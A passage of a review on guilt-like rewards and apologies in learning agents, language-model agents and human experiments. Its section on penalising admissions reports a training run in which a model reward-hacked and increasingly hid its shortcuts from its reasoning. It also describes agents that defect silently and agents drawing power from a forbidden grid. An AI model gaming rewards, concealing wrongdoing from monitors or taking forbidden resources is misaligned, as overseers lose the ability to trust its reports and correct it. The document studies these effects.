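Guilt-like rewards also failed in some settings. When agents could see only part of the map, the estimate of future earnings misled them and cooperation collapsed. In a seven-agent version of Harvest, inequity-averse agents that saw true rewards nearly stopped harvesting or fined each other, and the group's average return was −1,935.

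Mohamed and colleagues also included a control that ignored other agents and only rescaled each agent's own reward. In the Harvest game, this control scored higher than any of the social rewards on a measure that combines total earnings with equality. Some of the improvement credited to social motives may therefore come from changing the size of the reward. But the control doesn't penalize wrongdoing, so the result doesn't show how guilt would compare with such a penalty.

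*Integrated Altruistic and Fairness Preference Induces Advanced Mutual Cooperation* (Wei, Ogura and colleagues, 2022) describes another design, which combines altruism with a preference for equality and applies both to expected future earnings. In Cleanup and Harvest, it produced higher and more equal earnings than inequity aversion did. These newer results supersede the 2018 agents as a guide to building inequity-averse learners, but they don't cover guilt about expectations, so they don't supersede Nguyen and colleagues' work on it.

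### When selection sets the reward

In all of these experiments, researchers chose the social reward and kept it in place. Wang, Hughes and colleagues (2018) let it evolve instead in *Evolving Intrinsic Motivations for Altruistic Behavior*. Each agent had a reward network, a small neural network that computed an internal reward from all five players' recent or expected earnings. The agent learned to increase its own earnings plus this internal reward. The reward networks evolved on a slower timescale, through selection, copying and mutation in a population of 50 agents.

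Agents without reward networks ended up with a total of about 0 in Cleanup and 400 in Harvest. The results with reward networks depended on who played together and whose success counted:

- **Random partners, individual success:** Each agent had its own reward network, and selection favoured the networks of agents that earned the most. They did no better than agents without reward networks in Cleanup and only moderately better in Harvest.
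- **Similar partners, individual success:** Wang and colleagues grouped agents by how cooperative they had recently been. Selection still depended on individual earnings, but total earnings were now very high.
- **Random partners, group success:** All five players in a game used the same reward network, and selection favoured networks whose groups earned the most in total. This worked about as well as grouping similar agents, and about as well as the hand-designed inequity aversion of Hughes and colleagues.

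Altruistic rewards therefore did badly under selection on individual success unless cooperators mostly met each other. This agrees with Alger and Weibull's theory, in which moral preferences that others cannot see survive only if similar agents meet often enough. But grouping similar agents did not raise their earnings when they had no reward networks, so the agents needed both suitable partners and an internal reward that took account of others.

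Each solution also needed something that independent agents might not have. To group agents by cooperativeness in Cleanup, Wang and colleagues counted how long each had spent cleaning in the previous game, which the agents had no opportunity to fake. When a group shared one reward network, no player could gain an advantage by having a more selfish network than the others. A company could make its own agents share a network, but this would be much harder to arrange among competitors.

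The rewards that evolved in Cleanup look more like altruism than guilt. Wang and colleagues think it was enough there for agents to find others' earnings rewarding. The Harvest networks were more complex, but neither kind could represent guilt about a particular wrong, because their only input was earnings, not a record of who had harmed whom.

Of these experiments, this one comes closest to testing whether a guilt-like term would last. But it tests selection rather than self-modification, because the agents did not edit their own rewards or consider whether to keep them. *The Evolution of Altruistic Rationality Provides a Solution to Social Dilemmas* (2025) also lets preferences evolve while fitness depends on material payoffs, and its solution relies on reciprocity.

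### Taking the size of guilt from people

Mehta and Shah (2026), in *Calibrating Artificial Guilt*, tried to measure how much guilt an agent should have. They used data from 40 people who chose between a safe payoff and a lottery, sometimes for a partner as well as themselves, and regularly rated their happiness from 0 to 100. After a partner's bad outcome, people's happiness fell by an estimated 1.118 points more when they were responsible for it than when the partner was.

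They then trained pairs of agents on a similar task. When an agent chose the lottery and its partner got less than the lottery's average payoff, the agent lost the shortfall multiplied by a guilt weight. Agents chose the safe option about 10% of the time with a weight of 0, 15% with 0.5, 40% with 1 and 46% with 1.118. People had chosen it 48% of the time.

The match is less impressive than it looks. The estimate's standard error was 7.39, which gives a 95% interval of about −13 to 16, so the data are compatible with no guilt effect. The estimate was also measured in happiness points per bad outcome but used as a multiplier for lost payoff, so the units don't match. Mehta and Shah trained each version only once. Safe choices increased with the weight, so another weight slightly above 1 might have matched people even better.

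Mehta and Shah call the version with a weight of 1 a "shortfall penalty" and the version with a weight of 1.118 "calibrated guilt", but both use the same formula and differ only in the weight.

A fixed penalty would have the same average effect. Suppose the lottery pays either 15 above or 15 below its average, with equal chances. The partner then falls short by 15 half the time, so a guilt weight of 1.118 deducts about 8.4 per lottery on average. Deducting 8.4 every time the agent chose this lottery would make the same policy best, and would give the agent a steadier signal to learn from because the deduction wouldn't vary with the outcome.

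### Learning to fine other agents

Other researchers have trained agents to respond to sanctions. In *Investigating the Impact of Direct Punishment on the Emergence of Cooperation* (2023), punishment by victims made learning agents more cooperative. Punishment by third parties produced even more cooperation, but punishment by victims led to the highest total reward.

Tang, Kong and colleagues (2026) developed a more selective method in *Adaptive Punishment for Cooperation in Mixed-Motive Games*. Each agent learns which actions by others would most reduce its own reward. It then fines others for those actions, with larger fines for more harmful ones. If the fines fail to change their behaviour, it fines them less often.

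In one test, five agents could each contribute 1 to a pool, which the game tripled and divided equally. A contributor got back 0.6 of its own contribution, a loss of 0.4. Contributing should therefore have become the better choice if the other four each fined a free rider more than 0.1. But fines of 0.2 produced full cooperation only when punishers lost little by fining. Fines of 0.3 worked for every punisher loss that Tang and colleagues tested, though they added up to 1.2, three times the theoretical minimum. Learners may not respond reliably to a small advantage, so a guilt term set just above the minimum could also fail.

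The method did better than existing alternatives in four more complex games, mostly because it detected harmful actions well. In a coin-collecting game, agents earned 24.6 in total with a trained detector and 0.01 with an untrained one. When all the agents learned together, fining less often if fines had no effect made almost no difference. This suggests that designers should focus more on detecting harmful actions than on whether to respond with guilt or a fine.

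Tang and colleagues did not include guilt-prone agents, so their results don't show whether sanctions work better than guilt. They also avoided the second-order free-rider problem, because a built-in rule determines when each agent gives up some of its own payoff to punish.

### Training language models on moral rewards

Guilt-like rewards would be more useful if cooperation learned in simple games carried over to other situations. *Pedagogical Games* reports that this can happen with language models. Training a model with explicit moral rewards on purely numerical games reduced harmful actions by up to 35% in unrelated interactive environments. But this worked only when the games matched the model's abilities and involved contributing to a public good. Training on two-player reciprocity games, which most closely resemble the evolutionary models of guilt, did not carry over.

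Researchers can also give a language model something like guilt without changing its reward. In *Survival at Any Cost?* (2025), language-model agents had a simulated hormone level that stood for guilt. After drawing power from a forbidden grid, some apologised and tried to give power to the agents they had harmed. These agents described themselves as feeling guilty and had presumably learned from human writing what guilty people do. Their attempts at repair may come more from that knowledge than from any incentive.

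## What language-model agents do after wronging a partner

A language model's apology is weak evidence that it will behave differently next time. In *From Apology to Action*, Ufeoshi, Di Stefano and colleagues (2026) tested how well apologies predict behaviour. They told pairs of models how a round of the prisoner's dilemma had gone, let them apologise, and recorded what the models did next.

### Apologies and the next move

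The models were Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Mistral Large 3, and each played only against a copy of itself. Scores were losses, so lower was better. In one version of the game, each agent lost 2 if both cooperated and 8 if both defected. If only one defected, it lost nothing and its partner lost 10. This version is a donation game in which a cooperator loses 2 to spare its partner a loss of 8. A second version made mutual defection less harmful, and a third made mutual cooperation more harmful.

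Ufeoshi and colleagues told the agents the outcome of a round they had not played, which let the researchers test every outcome equally often. Each agent decided whether to apologise and gave a reason, saw what the other had written, and then chose whether to cooperate. In 480 pairs, the agents knew only this outcome. In another 7,680, they also read an invented history of one earlier round, including who had apologised for it. In the last 480, the agents could offer compensation. This made 8,640 records in total.

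GPT-5.5 and Gemini apologised almost every time they had defected, and rarely otherwise. Mistral was about as likely to apologise after being exploited as after exploiting its partner. Claude was more likely to apologise after exploiting its partner than after being exploited. The difference was 37 percentage points without a history and 14 with one.

Claude's apologies also depended on who had apologised before. After exploiting a cooperator, it apologised about 70% of the time if both agents had apologised in the earlier round, but only 23% if it alone had. This looks a little like social guilt, though it is stricter than the rule in Pereira and colleagues' model, where exploiting a cooperator always incurs guilt.

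The table shows how often each agent cooperated after the model had apologised.

| | Model, after exploiting its partner | Its partner | Model, after mutual defection | Its partner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Claude Opus 4.8** | 0.73 | 0.76 | 0.79 | 0.87 |
| **GPT-5.5** | 0.96 | 0.66 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| **Gemini 3.1 Pro** | 0.99 | 0.46 | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| **Mistral Large 3** | 0.48 | 0.21 | 0.49 | 0.50 |

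Claude cooperated less when it didn't apologise, at a rate of only 0.41 after exploiting its partner and 0.51 after mutual defection. Mistral showed the opposite pattern after mutual defection, cooperating at a rate of 0.49 with an apology and 0.94 without one. GPT-5.5 and Gemini apologised too consistently after defecting to allow a comparison.

These differences don't show that apologising changed anything, because the models chose when to apologise. Claude apologised more often when the invented history was friendly, and a friendly history could also have made it more cooperative. History can't be the whole explanation, since Ufeoshi and colleagues found the same pattern without one. But the three versions of the game could also have affected both how often the models apologised and how often they cooperated. A proper test would insert or remove apologies at random.

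GPT-5.5 and Gemini come closest to the evolutionary models' DGC strategy, which defects, shows guilt and then reforms. But in the evolutionary models a DGC partner accepts the show of guilt and cooperates, whereas more than half of the partners that Gemini had exploited defected against it in the next round. Rosenstock and O'Connor's guilt-prone players avoided this problem because their strategy combined apologising with forgiving. A designer who builds in only the apologising may get agents that reform and are then exploited.

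The reasons that models gave for apologising were little help in predicting whether cooperation would follow. After exploiting a partner, Claude and Mistral both sometimes chose "repair trust" from a list of reasons. When they did so with a history available, the model and its partner then both cooperated in about 74% of Claude's cases and 23% of Mistral's.

Some of the failures look more like confusion than insincerity. Claude sometimes proposed that both agents choose the option that meant defection, called this cooperating, and then chose it. It also apologised after some rounds of mutual cooperation. In the free-apology experiment, it did this only in the version where cooperating lost each agent 5. Taking turns to exploit each other in that version loses as much on average as always cooperating, so the usual condition for a repeated prisoner's dilemma doesn't hold. A guilt term would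 not help an agent that has misunderstood which choice harms its partner.

### Paying to apologise

Sarita Rosenstock told Science News that a chatbot gives up almost nothing when it apologises. An obvious remedy is to let it give something up. In the compensation experiment, an agent that apologised could take on some of its partner's loss. After one agent exploited another, the exploiter had a loss of 0 and its partner a loss of 10, so taking on 5 would make their losses equal.

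| After exploiting a partner | Apologies with payment | Average payment | Both cooperated after payment | Both cooperated after apology alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Claude Opus 4.8** | 14 of 30 | 3.7 | 3 of 14 | 9 of 16 |
| **GPT-5.5** | 29 of 30 | 4.4 | 29 of 29 | only one case |
| **Gemini 3.1 Pro** | 8 of 30 | 5.0 | 8 of 8 | 4 of 22 |
| **Mistral Large 3** | 30 of 30 | 3.5 | 1 of 30 | no cases |

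Gemini's results favor costly apologies the most. Gemini cooperated in all 30 cases, and its partner always cooperated after a payment but usually defected after words alone. Claude's results go the other way, and Mistral always paid but almost never got cooperation in return. Because the models chose when to pay, even Gemini's result could reflect some other difference between the cases in which it paid and those in which it didn't.

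The payments were large enough to matter, at least on paper. In two of the three versions, an agent that exploited a cooperator avoided a loss of 2, so any payment above 2 more than cancelled its gain. In the third, the gain was 5, and most of the models' average payments would have left the defector ahead. But the payments only changed the numbers shown to the agents before their next choice, and the experiment ended after that choice. Compensating a partner therefore took almost as little sacrifice as apologizing, because a model that paid 5 points lost no money, computing time or anything else it could have used later.

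The models in this experiment differed even more as victims than as offenders. Right after a partner exploited them, Mistral defected in 59 of 60 cases, Gemini in 39, Claude in 28 and GPT-5.5 in 2. Mistral also apologised every time it was the victim. GPT-5.5's perfect record after paying may therefore be due as much to its readiness to forgive as to the payments, especially since it was playing against itself.

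### Whether emotion affects the choice

A partner's remorse might affect a model more if it were shown in pictures. In *Reputation, Strategy, and Emotion Effects on Generative AI Cooperation*, de Melo, Feng and colleagues (2026) had models play 20 rounds of the prisoner's dilemma against scripted partners with computer-generated faces. Some partners looked regretful after exploiting the model and happy after mutual cooperation. Others looked happy after exploiting it and regretful after cooperating, as though they had missed a chance. The models received only the pictures, without captions.

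The older models (Claude 3.5, Gemini 2.0 Flash and GPT-4o) cooperated about 55% of the time with partners whose faces suggested good intentions and 44% with those whose faces suggested bad ones. Faces had no overall effect on the newer models (Claude 4.6, Gemini 3 and GPT-5.2), which reason at length before answering. These models responded far more to their partners' behavior, cooperating 91% of the time with partners that followed a generous strategy and 18% with those that followed an extortionate one. In one explanation, Claude 4.6 wrote that a partner's sad face suggested "genuine remorse", but it defected anyway to show that it would not tolerate exploitation.

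Unlike DGC agents, the newer language models act much like ordinary reciprocators, so an agent would gain little by displaying guilt without reforming. An agent that did reform would win their cooperation through its conduct, whether or not it displayed guilt. Faces still had some influence when other evidence conflicted, for example when a partner with a bad reputation behaved generously.

In the same experiment, Claude 4.6 and Gemini 3 each exploited a partner in the first round, then gave different reasons for cooperating in the second. Claude wrote that cooperating would signal remorse. Gemini wrote that 19 rounds remained, so it was worth risking a lower score to show that its first choice wasn't permanent. These explanations may not reflect how the models actually decided.

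The last round is a better test of the two motives, because an agent that cooperates only for the sake of future rounds has no reason to cooperate then. Against generous partners, Claude 4.6 always cooperated in the last round and GPT-5.2 always defected. Ufeoshi and colleagues told their models that they were playing a repeated game, so GPT-5.5 may have behaved excellently after apologising because it expected more rounds, which were never played. GPT-5.2's result may not apply to GPT-5.5, which is a different model, but researchers could easily test this by announcing that the next round is the last.

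Anger at unfairness provides stronger evidence that emotion can change models' choices. *Outraged AI* (Liu, Dai and colleagues, 2025) compared 4,068 simulated agents, based on four models, with 1,159 people in a task where an observer with 10 points watched somebody divide 30 points with a third person. The observer could give up points, from 0 to 9 depending on the trial, to reduce the divider's earnings to zero.

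Most of the models reported stronger feelings than people did, and their reports predicted their choices better than people's did. The correlation between pleasant feelings and punishing was −0.73 for o3-mini, an OpenAI reasoning model, and −0.19 for people. Liu and colleagues then ran the game without asking about feelings. Being asked made both people and models punish more, a causal effect that the correlations alone could not show. The effect was larger in three of the four models than in people.

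Liu and colleagues' study shows that *reporting* an emotion affects the choice, but not that an emotion drives it. A language model bases each answer on the text so far, so a large negative number it has just written to rate its feelings may by itself steer the next answer. That effect might be enough for a designer. Asking an agent before each move how guilty it feels could turn out to be a simple substitute for a guilt term, although Liu and colleagues studied outrage and didn't test this.

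The models were also less sensitive than people to how many points they had to give up. They punished a 16 to 14 split nearly as often as a 20 to 10 split, while people punished more as the split became more unfair. Such agents would be less likely to leave punishment to others, the usual weakness of sanctions, but they might destroy much value over trivial offences. This too may change when the points are worth something to the agent.

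### Estimating a guilt parameter

Economists can estimate how much guilt would explain a model's choices without asking what the model feels. *Aligning Large Language Model Agents with Rational and Moral Preferences* (Lu, Dhanda and colleagues, 2026) did this for GPT-4o, by now an old model. Its guilt parameter, β, is the weight an agent gives to being ahead, much as it is in the learning agents of Hughes and colleagues. The paper estimated β together with weights for envy and for the Kantian concern in Alger and Weibull's formula. It used data from 50 sessions of 18 games each and compared the model with 112 people who had played the same games.

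GPT-4o's β was 0.61, against 0.24 for people. To see what this means, take a prisoner's dilemma in which the second player moves after seeing the first player cooperate. If the second player also cooperates, both get 65. If the second player defects, the payoffs are 90 and 10, a lead of 80. Ignoring the other two weights, defecting is then worth

90 − 0.61 × 80 = 41.2 to GPT-4o, and

90 − 0.24 × 80 = 70.8 to the average person.

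Cooperating for 65 is better with the first value, while defecting is better with the second. In the experiment, GPT-4o cooperated in 98% of such cases and people cooperated in 31%.

But GPT-4o may just have been following a rule to cooperate with cooperators. The β needed to make cooperating worthwhile ranged from 0.08 to 0.56 across the six versions of this game. An agent with a β well above 0.56 would cooperate in all of them, and so would one that followed this rule and ignored the payoffs. GPT-4o's rate of returning cooperation stayed between 90% and 100%, whereas people's rose from 15% to 50% as cooperating became more attractive. Lu and colleagues treat the parameters as a summary of behaviour, not as the model's real preferences.

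The estimate also isn't very stable. *AI Governance Grounded in Experimental Economics*, by Chen, Hansen and Lu, describes the same project but gives a β of 0.67, and an envy weight of 0.18 rather than the earlier 0.04. Its description of such models as "nice but naïve" is probably more informative than either set of numbers, though it doesn't apply to every model. Lu and colleagues found that o3-mini and o4-mini almost never cooperated in these games, apart from accepting offers in a bargaining game.

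Telling GPT-4o to be selfish or to follow Kantian reasoning made little difference, so Lu and colleagues retrained it. They calculated what an agent with a given utility function would do in 400 prisoner's dilemmas, then trained the model on the worked solutions. They used a purely selfish function for one version and a function that gave equal weight to self-interest and Kantian morality for another.

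| | People | GPT-4o | Trained to be selfish | Trained to be Kantian |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Estimated guilt parameter** | 0.24 | 0.61 | 0.22 | 0.44 |
| **Returned cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma** | 31% | 98% | 0% | 89% |
| **Returned money in a trust game** | 33% | 95% | 55% | 88% |

Small amounts of training can evidently change how a model treats a partner who has just trusted it, and the change carried over to trust games, which were not in the training data. But the utility functions used to generate both sets of examples had a guilt weight of zero, so the experiment didn't train guilt in either model. The estimated parameter, β, changed because the behaviour changed. It is also a poor guide to that behaviour, since the selfish model had almost the same β as people but never returned cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma.

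The same method could train a model on a utility function that includes guilt, and Chen and colleagues suggest inequity aversion as one option. The guilt would then exist only in the calculation that produced the training examples. A fixed penalty for defecting on a cooperator would produce identical examples if it implied the same choices and the written reasoning mentioned only those choices. Training on reasoning that mentioned guilt would at least teach the model to describe its choices in terms of guilt, but Ufeoshi and colleagues' results suggest caution about relying on such descriptions.

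### Deducting for what an agent admits

A guilt term requires a way to detect that the agent has done wrong. Language models often apologise after a defection or mention in their reasoning that they are about to cheat, so a designer could make each such admission trigger a deduction.

Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), gives an example of how this can go wrong. In a small training run that was not part of any production model, the training put pressure on what the model wrote in its reasoning. The model sometimes took shortcuts to score well on a task without doing it properly, which researchers call reward hacking.

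During training, the model mentioned shortcuts 61% less in its reasoning. The share of shortcuts it took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%, and its solutions showed 26% more signs of shortcuts. In a similar run where the reasoning was no longer visible to the training process, the model mentioned shortcuts about as often at the end as at the beginning. The comparison makes it fairly clear that the pressure on the reasoning made the model mention shortcuts less.

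Suppose the model took 100 shortcuts at the start, 11 of them silently, and that the number of shortcuts increased at the same rate as the signs of them. By the end it would have taken 126, about 46 of them silently, and the number taken openly would have fallen only from 89 to 80. A designer who looked only at the wording would have concluded that the training was working well.

The donation game shows why guilt based on admissions would fail in the same way. With b = 2, c = 1 and a deduction of 1.5 for each admission, an agent facing a cooperator has three options:

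- Cooperate, for a reward of 1.
- Defect and admit it, for a reward of 0.5.
- Defect and say nothing, for a reward of 2.

The deduction makes cooperating better than defecting openly, but defecting silently is best. A larger deduction doesn't help, because the silent agent never incurs it. Unlike the agent that switches off its wrong-detector, this one needs no special access to its own code, because ordinary training can teach it to leave a sentence out.

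The designer could make silence risky. If an independent check caught half of all silent defections and deducted 4 for each one it caught, while an admitted defection still lost only 1.5, silent defection would be worth 2 − 0.5 × 4 = 0 on average. The agent would then do best to cooperate and, if it did defect, to admit it. But the independent check provides most of the deterrence, and a penalty of 4 for each defection it caught would deter defection even without admissions. The smaller deduction for admitting a defection is useful only because it encourages honesty after a lapse, when the partner may need to know about the damage.

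One answer is not to penalise anything a model writes in its reasoning, and the same argument applies to guilt. An agent's admissions help people find out what it did, but only while the agent has no reason to withhold them. An apology to a partner isn't the same as private reasoning, and nobody has run this test on apologies. But an agent can leave out an apology just as easily, and Claude already did so quite often after exploiting its partner.

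### What developers ask of a model that has erred

Developers who describe the character they want seem to prefer models that take responsibility without punishing themselves. In the constitution it published for its Claude models in January 2026, Anthropic asks Claude to care about the consequences of its mistakes, take ownership of them and learn from them, as a mature adult would. It says Claude can do this without excessive anxiety or self-flagellation. An Anthropic risk report, quoted in the forum post *Genuine question*, also describes training meant to instil honesty, warmth and a prosocial disposition, so that the model acts in new situations as "an idealized wise and morally serious human might".

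In the evolutionary models' terms, this is roughly DGC with the guilt cost set to zero. The agent notices the wrong and changes its behaviour, but isn't made to suffer. Without that suffering to keep out fakers, a developer has to rely on partners who judge the agent by its conduct, as the newer language models in de Melo and colleagues' experiment mostly do.

Asking a model to have this character doesn't guarantee that it will. When compensation was available, Claude Opus 4.8 apologised in all 30 cases after exploiting its partner, but both agents cooperated in the next round in only 12 of those cases. It is also unclear how long such a disposition would last in an agent that could edit itself, since no model in these experiments could change its own weights, instructions or reward.

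## What experiments on people show guilt does

Modellers base their models of guilt on experiments that show how guilty people behave. O'Connor sorts the findings into three kinds. People avoid wrongdoing because they expect it to make them feel guilty, they make amends once they do feel guilty, and they tend to punish remorseful wrongdoers less.

Agents in the models lose the guilt cost γ only after defecting, so evidence that guilt prevents wrongdoing does not support it. *The Role of Self-Blaming Moral Emotions in Major Depression*, a review, describes research in which people prone to guilt were less likely to lie for financial gain, exploit a legal loophole or misbehave at work. The closest match in the models is CGC, the guilt-prone cooperator, which gains no advantage from its guilt. The experiments that bear on γ are about what people do after they have behaved badly.

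### Cooperating after a lapse

DGC, the successful strategy in the models, defects, loses γ from its payoff and then cooperates. In 2003, Ketelaar and Au reported a similar pattern in people who had played uncooperatively in the first round of a bargaining game. Those who felt guilty cooperated more in the next round than those who didn't, even when that round came a week later. Ketelaar and Au think people treat the feeling as information about what their conduct will lead to. An agent in the evolutionary models gets no such information from γ.

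Skatova, Spence and colleagues (2017), in *Guilty repair sustains cooperation, angry retaliation destroys it*, found a similar effect in a repeated game about sharing electricity at home. Guilt led people to repair cooperation, while anger led them to retaliate and defect more. Selfish and prosocial players reported equal anger when others took too much, but prosocial players were less likely to act on it. Whether guilt restores cooperation may therefore depend as much on the victim's temperament as on the offender's remorse. Rosenstock and O'Connor found the same when they mixed guilt-prone players with grim triggers.

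Experiments show less clearly how much a guilty person will give up. In *The social function of the feeling and expression of guilt*, Julle-Danière, Whitehouse and colleagues (2020) had 109 pairs of friends or strangers balance a marble on a device for a shared reward of £20. The experimenters then told one player in each pair that their poor concentration and coordination had cut the reward to £15, and let that player divide the 15 coins, which couldn't be split equally. On average, these players gave away nine coins. Those who felt guiltier gave more, but only about a third of a coin more for each extra unit of guilt. All of them had been told that the failure was their fault, so the experiment doesn't show how much they would have given otherwise.

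### Self-punishment as a last resort

Oddly, the guilty agent loses γ and nobody receives it. In *When Guilt Evokes Self-Punishment*, Nelissen and Zeelenberg (2009) found that people sometimes accept such losses. In a scenario study, guilty people denied themselves pleasures. In an experiment, people who believed their poor performance had harmed a partner financially imposed penalties on themselves. Nelissen and Zeelenberg called this the Dobby effect, after the house-elf in the Harry Potter books who hurts himself when he disobeys.

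Nelissen and Zeelenberg state in Pacific Standard's *I Am Forever in Your Debt* that people punished themselves only if they couldn't compensate the victim. This fits poorly with the models, because a defector in a repeated game can always make amends by cooperating in the next round. One would therefore expect people not to punish themselves in that situation.

A model closer to this evidence would have the guilty agent give γ to its partner. The table shows what this would change over ten rounds under the social guilt rule, with b = 2, c = 1 and γ = 1.1.

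| Total score over ten rounds | γ goes to nobody | γ goes to the partner |
|---|---|---|
| **DGC against DGC** | 7.9 | 9 |
| **DGC against DGD** | −10.1 | 0.9 |
| **DGD against DGC** | 7 | 8.1 |
| **C against DGC** | 8 | 9.1 |

Two DGC agents now pay each other, so the payments cancel and they score 9 however large γ is. That removes the upper limit on γ in the contest with plain defectors. The condition for beating DGD, which keeps defecting and paying, is still γ > c. But plain cooperators keep the same lead over DGC, 0.1 in this example, so the population can still drift back to defection by the same route. Compensation wastes less than self-punishment, but it doesn't fix this main weakness of the 2017 model.

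Self-punishment may also make people less likely to repair the harm they caused. In an ice-water experiment that Discover magazine reported, people who had written about rejecting somebody kept their hands in the ice longer than people who had written about an ordinary interaction. Afterwards they felt less than half as guilty as people who had put their hands in warm water. If pain relieves guilt this well, it may leave people with less reason to help the victim. Writing about a rejection could also bring up shame or sadness, though, so they may not have been responding to guilt in particular.

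### What makes an apology convincing

Nelissen suggested to New Scientist that self-punishment signals remorse when no less painful signal is available. Ohtsubo and Watanabe (2009), in *Do Sincere Apologies Need to Be Costly?*, developed a model of such signals and tested it on people. Let b_e be the gain from exploiting somebody once, b_c the gain from one round of cooperation, and w the chance that the relationship continues after each round. An apology that costs a will separate sincere people from cheats when

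b_e < a < b_c × w/(1 − w).

This puts O'Connor's argument for costly apologies into a formula. In the earlier example of an apology that cost 5, the two limits were 2 and 10.

Ohtsubo and Watanabe ran three experiments with Japanese undergraduates:

- **A late return (60 people):** Participants imagined that a friend had kept their electronic dictionary for a week. The friend either just apologised or also bought them lunch.
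- **A changed shift (77 people):** In one of three stories, a friend's change of shift ruined the participant's preparation for a test. The friend either apologised at their next chance meeting or rebooked a flight to apologise sooner.
- **An unfair split (42 people):** A fictitious partner kept 800 of 1,000 yen and sent the message "I am sorry but I had no choice", either free or for a fee of 500 yen that went to the experimenter.

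In all three, people judged the costly apology to be more sincere by about one standard deviation. The changed shift and the unfair split are the closest human counterparts to γ, because in both the apologiser lost something and the victim gained nothing. After the unfair split, seven of the 21 people who got a free apology sent a complaint, compared with one of the 21 who got a costly one. The effects were large, but the samples were small and most of the wrongs were imaginary.

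A follow-up experiment poses a bigger problem for treating γ as a plain loss. In one version of a story, the offender waited an hour outside the victim's workplace to apologise, and in another, a train accident stranded the offender for an hour. Participants rated sincerity at 4.67 out of 5 after the voluntary wait, 3.41 after the accident and 3.83 when the offender lost no time. The lost hour raised the rating only when the offender had chosen to lose it for the victim's sake. An agent whose program automatically deducts γ after each defection seems more like the stranded offender than the one who chose to wait.

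An apology that seems more sincere may not earn more forgiveness. When Ohtsubo and Watanabe made it clear that the offender couldn't have foreseen the harm, costly apologies still seemed more sincere but did not significantly increase forgiveness. Ohtsubo and Higuchi failed to replicate that pattern with nearly 800 people in *Apology Cost Is More Strongly Associated With Perceived Sincerity Than Forgiveness*, although cost still mattered more for sincerity than for forgiveness.

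Earlier experiments with repeated games, which Ohtsubo and Watanabe review, also had conflicting results. One found that costly apologies worked better than free ones, another found that free apologies did little, and a third found that free apologies worked and that adding a cost made no significant difference. So people do read a voluntary sacrifice as a sign of sincerity, but there is weaker evidence that it restores cooperation, which the models also require.

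Victims may not recognise guilt without such a sacrifice. In the marble experiment, Julle-Danière and colleagues showed some victims a video of their partner receiving the bad news and others a neutral video. The two groups did not differ significantly in how guilty they thought their partner looked. Victims also took more money back from close friends who seemed guilty, whereas one would hope that a signal of remorse would lead them to take less. That result disappeared when the researchers removed ten extreme values, so it is weak evidence.

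### Who pays for the repair

All the evolutionary models of guilt described so far use two-player games, in which amends can only come out of the offender's own payoff. De Hooge, Nelissen and colleagues (2011), in *What Is Moral About Guilt?*, ran experiments in which other people were also present. Guilty participants treated their victim better, but at the expense of those other people rather than themselves.

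A guilty person dividing 12 points between herself, her victim and a bystander might keep 4, give the victim 6 and leave the bystander with 2, instead of giving everyone 4. Her guilt has changed her behaviour without reducing her own payoff, so a modeller who measured γ by that payoff would record it as zero. The group is no better off either, because the victim's 2 extra points come from the bystander.

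De Hooge and colleagues induced guilt and measured behaviour in several ways, which makes their finding more convincing than a single experiment would. It is consistent with the studies in which guilty people gave up their own money, because those studies included no bystander to take the money from. The finding suggests that guilt is directed at a particular victim, which the models leave out because each agent has only one partner at a time.

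### Living up to expectations

Economists model guilt as guilt aversion, which depends on what the other person expected. *Promises & Partnership* (Charness and Dufwenberg, 2004) tested this with a game in which player A can either take 5 for each player or trust player B. If A trusts B, B can keep 14 and leave A with nothing, or accept 10 and roll a die that gives A a five-in-six chance of 12. If A gets nothing, A can't tell whether B was selfish or the roll was unlucky.

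In this theory, B's guilt from choosing the selfish option is B's sensitivity to guilt multiplied by how likely B thinks A considered the generous option. Suppose the sensitivity is 6. If B thinks A was 80% confident that B would be generous, the selfish option is worth 14 − 4.8 = 9.2 to B, so B does better with the generous option, which pays 10. If B thinks A was only 50% confident, the selfish option is worth 11, so B chooses it. A promise should therefore make B more trustworthy by raising A's expectations.

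When B had promised to be generous, players in both roles made the cooperative choice more than twice as often, and successful partnerships were more than four times as common. But the players who made promises may have intended to be generous anyway.

The evidence about expectations also has more than one explanation. Plus Magazine describes an experiment in which 30 volunteers played repeated trust games and typically returned about as much as they thought the investor expected. Guilt aversion would produce this pattern, but so would a false consensus effect, in which generous people assume that everybody expects generosity.

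In *Testing Guilt Aversion*, Ellingsen, Johannesson and colleagues (2007) separated the two by asking recipients to guess how much they would get, then showing each guess to the person about to decide. Recipients didn't know their guesses would be shown, so they had no reason to exaggerate. In the simplest version, 84 people each divided 120 Swedish kronor with a stranger. Recipients expected 32% on average and got 24%. The correlation between a recipient's guess and the gift was −0.075, which is indistinguishable from zero. It was also close to zero in two trust games, one nearly identical to the game that Charness and Dufwenberg used.

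With 84 pairs, the 95% interval for that correlation runs from about −0.28 to 0.14, which leaves room for a weak effect of expectations but not a strong one, at least among strangers dividing small sums. Givers may also feel less bound by a guess that an experimenter passes on than by an expectation they created with a promise. Still, this is the best direct test of the three, and it suggests that designers who base an agent's guilt on its partner's expectations, as Nguyen and colleagues did, are copying a theory of people more than how people have been observed to behave.

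### Guilt and shame

Someone who has done wrong often feels ashamed as well as guilty, so an experiment that induces one emotion may induce both. Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Human neurocomputational mechanisms of guilt-driven and shame-driven altruistic behavior*, tried to separate the two. Forty-two people lay in a brain scanner and estimated numbers of dots alongside three other deciders. If anyone answered wrongly, a receiver supposedly got an electric shock. The experimenters varied the strength of the shock and how many deciders had made the mistake, and participants decided how much money to give the receiver. Afterwards, participants rated how guilty and ashamed each outcome had made them feel.

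The severity of the harm affected guilt more than shame (estimated effects of 0.74 and 0.23), while personal responsibility affected shame more than guilt (0.93 and 0.57). Both emotions went with higher compensation, but guilt had about twice the effect. Of the eight formulas that Zhu and colleagues compared, this one fitted people's payments best:

compensation = κ × (harm ÷ number of wrongdoers) + η

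Here κ is a person's sensitivity to their share of the harm, and η is the amount they give regardless of that share. If both are 1, someone who alone causes a level-4 shock gives 5 tokens, and four people who cause it together give 2 each. In the evolutionary models, an agent loses the same amount γ to guilt whether it has done a little harm or a lot.

The best formula also left out self-interest, so it didn't account for what people were losing. Participants could lose at most 5 yuan, however, and Zhu and colleagues caution that people might well behave differently if compensation were expensive.

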